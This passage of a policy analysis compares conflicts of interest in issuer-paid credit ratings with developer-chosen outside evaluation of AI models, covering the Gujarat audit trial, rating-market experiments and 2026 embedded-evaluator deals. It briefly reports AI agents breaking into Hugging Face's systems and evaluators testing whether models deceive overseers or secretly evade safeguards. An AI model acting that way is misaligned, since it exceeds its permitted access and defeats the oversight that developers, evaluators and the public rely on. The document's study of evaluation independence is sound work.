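The comparison of average accuracy is more useful. S&P's advantage over Egan-Jones may well come from private information, but Fitch also works for issuers and was no more accurate than Egan-Jones, so access to such information evidently doesn't guarantee better ratings. Organising public information can also be valuable. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, studied the ratings that Moody's introduced in 1909, before any rules depended on them. Public information largely explained those ratings, yet they still moved bond yields.

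Private information matters more for structured finance, where the arranger controls the loan data. An investor-paid agency could not rate these securities unless the arranger had to share that data with it. Switching to investor-paid ratings would therefore also require a disclosure rule.

### What paying investors want

Investors don't always want accurate ratings. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper defending the issuer-pays model, Mandel (2020) argues that investors' preferences change once they own a bond. Before buying, they want a cautious rating because it lowers the price. Afterwards, they want the agency to be slow to downgrade, so that their portfolios look sound to clients and regulators.

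Mandel also points out that under investor-pays, insurers, mutual funds and pension funds would pay for the ratings that households and regulators use to check whether these institutions are taking too much risk. American households and nonprofits directly held less than 7 percent of corporate bonds in 2019, and these institutions held much of the rest on behalf of others.

A regulated investor may itself want a generous rating, as in Opp and colleagues' model. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, sees the same motive in banks, insurers and bond funds. Charging them for ratings instead of the issuer would not remove that motive.

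Some experimental evidence suggests that clients' interests can bias investor-paid ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes a study in which participants' ratings of a company shifted according to whether the client stood to gain or lose if the company did well. The bias appeared for both riskier and safer companies, but was smaller when the company's investors were more sophisticated.

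Mandel predicts that investor-paid agencies would be under strong pressure not to downgrade bonds in a downturn. Existing investor-paid agencies have behaved differently so far. Rapid Ratings identified default risk sooner than Moody's, and Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often than its issuer-paid rivals. But their customers were investors who chose to subscribe and presumably wanted early warnings. If a law made every insurer and pension fund pay, the largest customers might be the ones with the most to lose from a downgrade.

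### Mandel's case for issuer payment

The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank where Mandel is chief economic strategist, published his paper. The paper lists no funder. Huitsing (2024) reviewed the institute for the website Media Bias Fact Check, in *Progressive Policy Institute (PPI)*, and criticises it for not being transparent about its finances. This isn't evidence that a rating agency paid for the paper, but readers can't rule that out.

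Mandel's main evidence is that ratings put securities in the right order even in the crisis. Mandel combined Moody's and S&P's reports to the SEC on ratings from 2006:

| Rating in 2006 | RMBS in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

The order is right, but the levels are far too high. If "prime" here means the top grade, the rate for RMBS was more than a hundred times Fitch's ten-year estimate for AAA corporate bonds. Agencies say they only rank debts, and by that standard the table supports Mandel. But a pension fund that may buy only AAA bonds depends on the level as well as the order.

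Mandel also argues that investors can judge agencies by whether they follow their published methods. This is a sensible test, but S&P and Moody's both failed it before the crisis, when they gave CDOs their top grade on easier terms than they had published. He says the government's cases against the two agencies lacked enough evidence for a finding of fraud, but the settlements left that question undecided.

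A strong argument for issuer-paid ratings is that the agency can publish them for everyone to examine, whereas subscribers to an investor-paid agency have a reason to keep its ratings to themselves. Public ratings help small investors who can't afford a subscription, and they let academics check the agencies' record.

Lucas criticises the issuer-pays model but doubts that ending it would be enough. Issuance of new subprime bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing by 2008, so S&P could no longer win much business by keeping subprime ratings high, yet many remained too high. In July 2008, analysts at UBS, the bank where Lucas had done research, named 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 later did. At the time, S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade and only 36 CC, the grade Lucas considers right for bonds certain to default.

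Lucas concludes that only a lack of skill can explain S&P's ratings, and he blames decades of guaranteed business for the decline in skill. He would require agencies to earn part of their income by selling research to investors. His evidence shows that removing the prospect of new fees didn't quickly produce accurate ratings, but he is too sure of the reason. S&P still had other business with the same banks, and it may have been reluctant to admit how wrong it had been while investors were looking for someone to sue. Lucas also uses his own team's forecasts as part of the benchmark, though the later losses support them.

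### Egan-Jones

Egan-Jones, founded in 1995, sold ratings to investors and so had no issuer to please, but its customers had interests of their own. The SEC sanctioned the agency in January 2013, and according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, its staff had known what positions clients held. An analyst who knows a subscriber's positions also knows which ratings will please that subscriber, much as an analyst at S&P knew what the arranger wanted.

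Egan-Jones later took on issuer-paid work as well, and its business now looks very different from a subscription service for bond investors. It is an NRSRO and, according to a PEI Events profile, rated over 3,000 private debt deals in 2025, or about 12 every working day. The profile also says that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American state insurance regulators set common standards, recognises the agency as a credit rating provider.

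Private debt has fewer of the safeguards that made Egan-Jones look promising in its early years. A private loan may have only a handful of holders, so there is no large group of subscribers to share the cost of a rating and no active market price to expose a bad one. The borrower wants a high rating because it makes the loan cheaper. An insurer that buys the loan may want one too, if it reduces the capital the insurer must hold. Neither has much reason to ask for a stricter rating, whichever of them pays the fee.

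## Experiments and reforms that take the choice of assessor away from the assessed

Changing who pays for a rating doesn't settle who picks the agency or who checks its work. Under issuer-pays, the issuer pays the agency and selects it, and an inaccurate rating may go unnoticed until the debt defaults. A company could instead pay an assessor picked by a regulator, or pick its own assessor knowing that a third party might repeat the work. The best test of such arrangements comes from pollution audits in India.

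### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor measures air and water pollution in three seasons and reports to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Originally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors could lose their certification for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

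*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market where these safeguards had failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

The researchers ran a two-year trial with the board, covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

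- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

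Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The table shows how often each set of readings was within the legal limit, based on the study's estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Colleges' readings within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the cut was 19 points.

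Auditors under the old system also often reported plants as just within the legal limit. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, they put 73 percent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. The practice became less common under the new system but didn't end. Auditors still put 39 percent of plants in that range, compared with the colleges' 14 percent.

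Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

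The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from accurate audits. The board seldom closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation, but it ordered or threatened one of these penalties in over 70 percent of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit.

### Why the trial can't say which change worked

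Every plant under the new system got all four changes. Testing each combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, too small for useful estimates. Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on one another. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring will still skip the measurements. A well-paid auditor that nobody checks can keep the fee without doing the work, and one that is checked but still needs plants to hire it gains from a reputation for leniency.

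We have some hints about the separate effects. When auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the pay change came at the start of a new year for every plant in the group, so something else could have contributed. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after a college repeated one of their readings. This tentatively suggests that checks can help even when the assessed plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

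The trial is strong evidence that the package worked in Gujarat, but weaker evidence that taking away issuers' choice of agency would fix credit ratings. Gujarat's old audit market was exceptionally bad, whereas Moody's and S&P at least did the analysis they were paid for.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. Plants therefore still pay for their audits but no longer choose their auditors. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the board had approved repeat measurements but not yet introduced them, and that its own officials reviewed the audit reports instead. Neither organisation gives figures for the accuracy of audits under this partial version. If the repeat measurements produced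 most of the gains in the trial, Gujarat has left out the most useful part.

### Checking a reading and checking a forecast

A second team can repeat an auditor's pollution reading within days, using the same equipment at the same chimney. Pollution varies from day to day, but repeated checks soon expose an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the second team's. A credit rating is harder to check because it is a forecast, and a single default doesn't show that it was wrong.

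If an agency gives BBB to bonds that deserve BBB-minus, Fitch's historical rates imply that 7.26 percent of them will default within ten years, rather than the 3.74 percent expected of BBB bonds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a checker would need to follow roughly 250 unrelated bonds for ten years. Mortgage securities tend to fail together, so the checker would need far more of them, preferably from several decades.

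A regulator could hire a second team to rerun the agency's model on the same loans. This would have caught S&P's departures from its published target for AAA, but not a mistaken correlation assumption that both teams shared. Gujarat's accuracy bonus would be harder still to copy, because paying an agency for agreeing with a second opinion would discourage it from being the first to report trouble.

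### Rating markets in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the true quality of every product, so a false rating is easy to identify. Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation*, put 86 students into pairs, one acting as issuer and the other as rating agency, for 20 rounds. In each round the issuer had a product that was equally likely to be good or bad. Without knowing which, it decided whether to request a rating. The agency then saw the true quality and published a good or bad rating, with these payoffs:

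| What happened | Issuer earned | Agency earned |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 95 | 10 |
| True good rating | 160 | 100 |
| True bad rating | 20 | 100 |
| False good rating | 160 | 90 or 50 |

About half the pairs played with the small penalty for a false rating, and the rest played with the large one. In a single round, an agency always earns the most by telling the truth. An issuer that expects a truthful rating should therefore not request one, because it earns 90 on average with a rating and 95 without. Over many rounds, however, both earn more if the agency rates everything as good and the issuer keeps requesting ratings. The agency then averages 95 a round with the small penalty or 75 with the large one, instead of 10.

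Many pairs settled into this arrangement without being able to talk. With the small penalty, issuers requested ratings in 79 percent of rounds, and agencies called bad products good 57 percent of the time. With the large penalty, the figures were 71 and 46 percent. The fivefold increase in the penalty made no statistically significant difference overall. Issuers were more likely to request another rating if the agency had called a bad product good in its last one. False ratings became much rarer in the final round, when agencies had no future requests to lose.

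The agency in the experiment had to publish every rating and earned the same fee whatever it reported. Bolton and colleagues favour both of these remedies. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, had won a partial version of them when the three big agencies agreed to charge for structured deals before starting their analysis. The two remedies stop an issuer from paying only for ratings it likes, but the issuer can still take its next deal to another agency.

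But the game has no investors, so a good rating is worth 160 to the issuer no matter how often the agency lies. It also has no second agency, and losing the client costs the agency most of its income.

Another experiment tested the source of payment separately from other incentives. In *Rating Agencies – An Experimental Analysis of Their Remuneration Model*, Bühren and Pleßner found that agencies gave comparable ratings whether issuers, investors or the experimenter paid them. But investors followed a recommendation more often when they had paid for it, and issuers betrayed investors' trust more often when issuers or investors had paid than when the experimenter had. Together, the two experiments suggest that the hope of repeat business biases ratings more than the fee does, but they differ in too many ways to establish this.

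### What regulators changed

The reforms that followed the crisis each changed a different part of the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who funds the assessor | Who selects it | Who else checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment board (proposed) | Issuer | Board | Not settled |
| US Rule 17g-5 | Issuer | Issuer | Rival agencies, if they choose to |
| EU rotation | Issuer | Issuer, with a time limit | No change |
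| US insurers' mortgage securities | Regulators | Regulators | Regulators, as the client |

The assignment board was the reform closest to Gujarat's random draw. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, required the SEC to study a system in which the issuer and its bankers could not choose the agency that first rated a structured security. The SEC then had to create such a system by rule, to the extent it judged this necessary or appropriate.

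SEC staff delivered the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), on which the commission itself expressed no view. According to the law firm Orrick, the report compared an assignment system with changes to Rule 17g-5 and new ways of paying agencies, and recommended a roundtable. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but never set up an assignment system, so there is no evidence on how one would perform.

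The main objection to assignment is that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to do it well. Lucas already blames guaranteed business for the agencies' loss of skill. In Gujarat, paying for accuracy could address this objection, but a ratings board would need years to measure accuracy. A board could still refuse work to agencies that broke their own published methods, which might have restrained S&P and Moody's before 2008.

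### Sharing deal data with rivals

Rule 17g-5 leaves the choice of agency with the arranger but is meant to expose that agency to competition. The SEC amended the rule in 2009 so that other agencies could see the same information as the hired agency. The hired agency must list the structured deals it is currently rating on a password-protected website, with links to the arranger's data. This removed an obstacle that had kept agencies from rating such deals without an invitation.

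By 2013 the industry had largely come to like the rule. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013) quotes Fitch's head of structured finance as saying that all the agencies now got the same information. But the point of sharing it was to encourage uninvited ratings, and Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* describes scepticism from the beginning that many would appear. (Intralinks sells services for sharing deal documents.)

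The scepticism seems justified, because nobody pays for an uninvited rating. An agency that publishes a harsh one pays for the analysis itself and annoys an arranger it would like as a client. An agency funded by subscribers has less to fear from arrangers, but still needs enough subscribers. Arrangers complained instead about the burden, and the law firm Cadwalader titled its memo *Recent Changes to SEC Rating Agency Reform Impose Burdensome Requirements*. Foreign regulators and firms warned of conflicts with local law, and in May 2010 the SEC temporarily exempted deals outside the United States.

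### Rotation in Europe

The 2013 European law that required two ratings for structured products also required issuers to rotate rating agencies, but only for resecuritisations, which are securities built from other securitised debt, such as CDOs of mortgage bonds. An issuer may generally use the same agency for these deals for up to four years and must then stop using it for a period. Banks have sold very few resecuritisations in Europe since the crisis, so there is almost no evidence on how well the rule works.

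In theory, rotation creates more final rounds like the one in Keser and colleagues' experiment, when agencies had less reason to lie. But the issuer still picks the next agency, and the outgoing agency may want other business from the issuer or hope to be rehired after the break. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not prevent widespread false reporting. The usual objection to rotation is that each new agency has to learn the client's business, which is a lot of work for a modest benefit.

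### Assessments that insurance regulators commissioned

American insurance regulators went furthest, taking over both the funding and the choice of assessor. Until 2009, the capital an insurer had to hold against a mortgage security depended on the security's agency rating. According to the NAIC, the insurance commissioners' association, keeping that system after the mass downgrades would have raised life insurers' capital charges on these securities from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion.

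A life insurers' trade group complained that the rating agencies failed to distinguish securities facing a total loss from those facing a minor one (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). The complaint had merit, since most AAA mortgage securities eventually lost little despite their downgrades. In November 2009 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, chose the investment manager PIMCO to reassess insurers' residential mortgage-backed securities. A year later BlackRock, another investment manager, began doing the same for commercial mortgage-backed securities.

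Both firms traded in the markets they were assessing, which was a conflict of interest, but Becker and Opp (2013), in *Replacing Ratings*, found no evidence that anyone exploited the new system for trading. The rule that converted the assessments into capital requirements was a larger problem. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, conclude that the reform effectively eliminated capital requirements for mortgage securities without government backing and saved insurers over $18 billion in capital.

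Much of the relief came from how the new rule treated securities that insurers had already written down. Suppose a security with a face value of $100 is expected to lose $20, and the insurer already records it at $75. The write-down covers the expected loss, so the security can qualify for the lowest capital charge. But insurers hold capital for losses worse than expected, and this security could still lose $50. The insurer would therefore have too little capital even if PIMCO's estimate were honest.

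Insurers responded by keeping poorly rated mortgage securities they might otherwise have sold. By 2015, these securities made up 40 percent of the high-yield assets in their bond portfolios. According to AAM's *NAICs Updated Grid and Bond Designations What Insurers Need to Know* (2026), the NAIC's own grades still bring lower capital charges than agency ratings do.

Defenders of the reform can fairly say that the old ratings were a poor measure of loss and that forcing insurers to sell in 2009 would have made the crisis worse. But the insurers had asked for the change and gained from it. Although they no longer chose the assessor, they still had influence over the regulators who did and who wrote the capital rule.

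## Who pays for outside evaluation of AI models

AI developers usually choose the outside evaluators of their models, as issuers choose rating agencies, but some evaluators refuse developers' money. The terms vary by evaluator and have changed quickly since September 2026.

According to OpenAI, outside teams have tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined, among other things, whether the model would deceive its overseers and how well it could carry out cyberattacks. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out that developers either invite or hire such evaluators, and control the terms either way. Some developers gave evaluators little information about the models and very little time.

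In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and demands for closer scrutiny grew. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The industry calls outsiders who work inside a company with this access embedded evaluators.

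### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, September 18, 2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That figure doesn't show what Anthropic pays Accenture for an evaluation.

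Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will also use other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

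The two companies also have other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture that includes a practice built around Claude and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The companies are also investing together in a centre that designs AI products for Accenture's clients. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt the models that Faculty evaluates. An alarming report on Claude could hurt that business even if someone else paid for the evaluation. But Accenture is so large that it could afford to lose Anthropic's evaluation fees, while a small evaluator might not be able to.

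Anthropic originally described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. But CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October the company said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR, a nonprofit, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### METR at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has much better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

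METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can make METR remove information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

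Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open, according to CNA. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and disclosure of any limits on access.

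Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | Like an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

In October, METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was in the first tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable review, much as an arranger could leave an unwelcome rating unpublished. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

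Anthropic also said that an evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. SecureBio's terms don't yet meet the condition on publishing. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic raises doubts about its independence, even if Accenture could manage without that business.

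### Who pays METR

Donations fund METR, which takes no payment for assessing the risks of AI companies' models. It does accept access to the models and free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and charge for model use. The donors it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists.

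In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This is a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator, but less than Anthropic and Accenture's planned investment, which averages at least $200 million every six months.

Critics still doubt METR's independence even though it refuses fees. Some, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, object to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

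METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties. They are a possible source of bias that a rule against fees can't remove, though they aren't evidence that METR has softened any particular finding. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement. METR would then lose no fees, but it would lose access it needs for its work.

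### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors it had chosen: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will focus on whether OpenAI's models behave as intended (what the industry calls alignment) and whether its safeguards would catch a model that didn't. In the table, a dash marks terms missing from press reports on the agreements.

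| Assessor | What it will examine | Team and duration | Who pays | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI without being caught | Six people, four months | – | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training | – | – | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | METR, under its no-payment policy | – |
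| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | One report, on released models only, subject to redactions |

(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes.)

It is unclear who is paying for Apollo's and Goodfire's work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do but mentions no fee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, because its analysis is meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible buyer can influence an assessor even without paying a fee, though Goodfire's refusal suggests it values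 its independence.

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI for the pilot. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

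Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal, so the public would learn nothing from this pilot about a model that OpenAI withheld because it was unsafe. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

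Apollo has unusual rules about publishing what it learns in interviews. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

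METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and OpenAI will give it saved versions of the model and records from its monitoring systems. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but most of the limits the article criticises appear in the assessors' own announcements. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second METR study, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

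### What the assessors can see

These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If other employees approach its assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

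OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The programme is indeed new, but an assessor who must ask the company for each new contact will find it harder to learn about a problem the company would prefer to hide.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this.

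Time also limits what assessors can see. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit first got two days at OpenAI, and eventually six. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### The researchers' letter

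On September 18, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, was among the signatories. The Straits Times quotes these minimum conditions for an organisation that supplies evaluators:

- No frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models) should own or govern it.
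- It should have no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition because of its joint business with Anthropic. METR refuses fees, which goes further than the third condition, since that would still allow a developer to pay a fixed fee. None of the three conditions concerns who chooses the evaluator, so an evaluator could satisfy them all and still hope that a mild report would lead the developer to invite it back.

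### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so developers pay them no fee. A developer also can't replace either institute with a private competitor that has the same official standing. But an institute with no legal right to see unreleased models needs the developer's consent to see them, as METR does.

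Governments can also fund private evaluators. METR lists the AI Security Institute among its donors, so the British government already pays for some of METR's work. The developer pays nothing in that case, but still decides whether to give METR access to its models.

### What laws require

American lawmakers have begun to regulate AI evaluators, often as independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the laws and bills. Their summary describes how officials would approve evaluators but mostly leaves open who would match them with developers, so some answers in the last column are tentative.

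| Measure | Status | What it does | Does the developer choose its assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Probably |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Lets a state agency designate IVOs, but obliges no developer to use one | Probably, if it wants an assessment |
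| California AB 1405 | Companion to SB 813 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | Probably, since registration doesn't assign auditors |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Lets the state select up to five IVOs for a pilot | The state selects the group; the choice within it is unclear |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by a licensed IVO | Unclear, but only from IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department |
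| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Yes |

Of the state laws in the table, only Illinois's clearly requires developers to undergo an assessment. Qualified professionals must carry out the assessment, which covers catastrophic risks. California's SB 813 lets developers decline assessment, but it requires IVOs to show expertise, independence and documented methods before the state's Government Operations Agency designates them.

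Connecticut goes furthest in taking the choice of assessor away from developers, since the state picks the participating IVOs and sets the risk standards they apply. Elsewhere, a list of approved assessors would set a minimum standard but could still let a developer pick the one it expected to be most lenient. Issuers had the same freedom to choose among officially recognized rating agencies.

Other measures are at an earlier stage. A Virginia law passed in April 2026 lets a state commission study whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for them. A federal discussion draft from June would make CAISI the main body that licenses IVOs to assess frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the bills acknowledge a lack of standards for judging AI systems or IVOs.

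The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the largest American AI companies signed on September 29, lets each company choose its evaluator. Formosa Deportiva quotes the phrase "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" from the accord and reports that funding, access and reporting remained undecided. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access. He hopes he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to that access.

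## Whether developer-paid AI evaluation invites the same bias

The fee was only one of several conditions that put pressure on rating agencies. Some of these conditions already exist in AI evaluation, and others may soon develop.

| Condition | Credit ratings before 2008 | AI evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed party selects and pays | Yes | Almost always selects; pays some evaluators, though METR and Transluce refuse fees |
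| Assessors may disagree | Yes, especially on complex securities | Very likely, but two evaluators rarely examine the same question |
| Unfavourable results can stay unpublished | Yes | Depends on the contract |
| Errors surface late | Yes, often after years | Early for everyday abilities, late for rare or hidden dangers |
| The verdict has legal or commercial value | Very high | Low for most safety evaluations but growing; high for leaderboard rankings |
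| A few clients supply most of the income | Yes, in structured finance | Yes for evaluators that live on large developers' fees, no for those that live on donations |

The developer's power to choose its evaluator is the strongest parallel with credit ratings, because even an evaluator that refuses fees needs the developer's invitation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that evaluators may avoid or soften critical findings to keep their access to future models. In the earlier condition for inflation, G > δ × p × V, the gain G would then be continued access instead of a fee. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know this pressure firsthand, though their employers would also benefit from more demand for audits.

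Evidence from other industries suggests that selection matters. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites research on American car emissions tests, which found that owners were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car. Stations with more chances to sell drivers other services also passed more cars that broke the limits. This second finding is relevant to evaluators such as Accenture that have other business with a developer. But another study found that the hope of selling other services didn't lower the quality of expert reports on takeovers.

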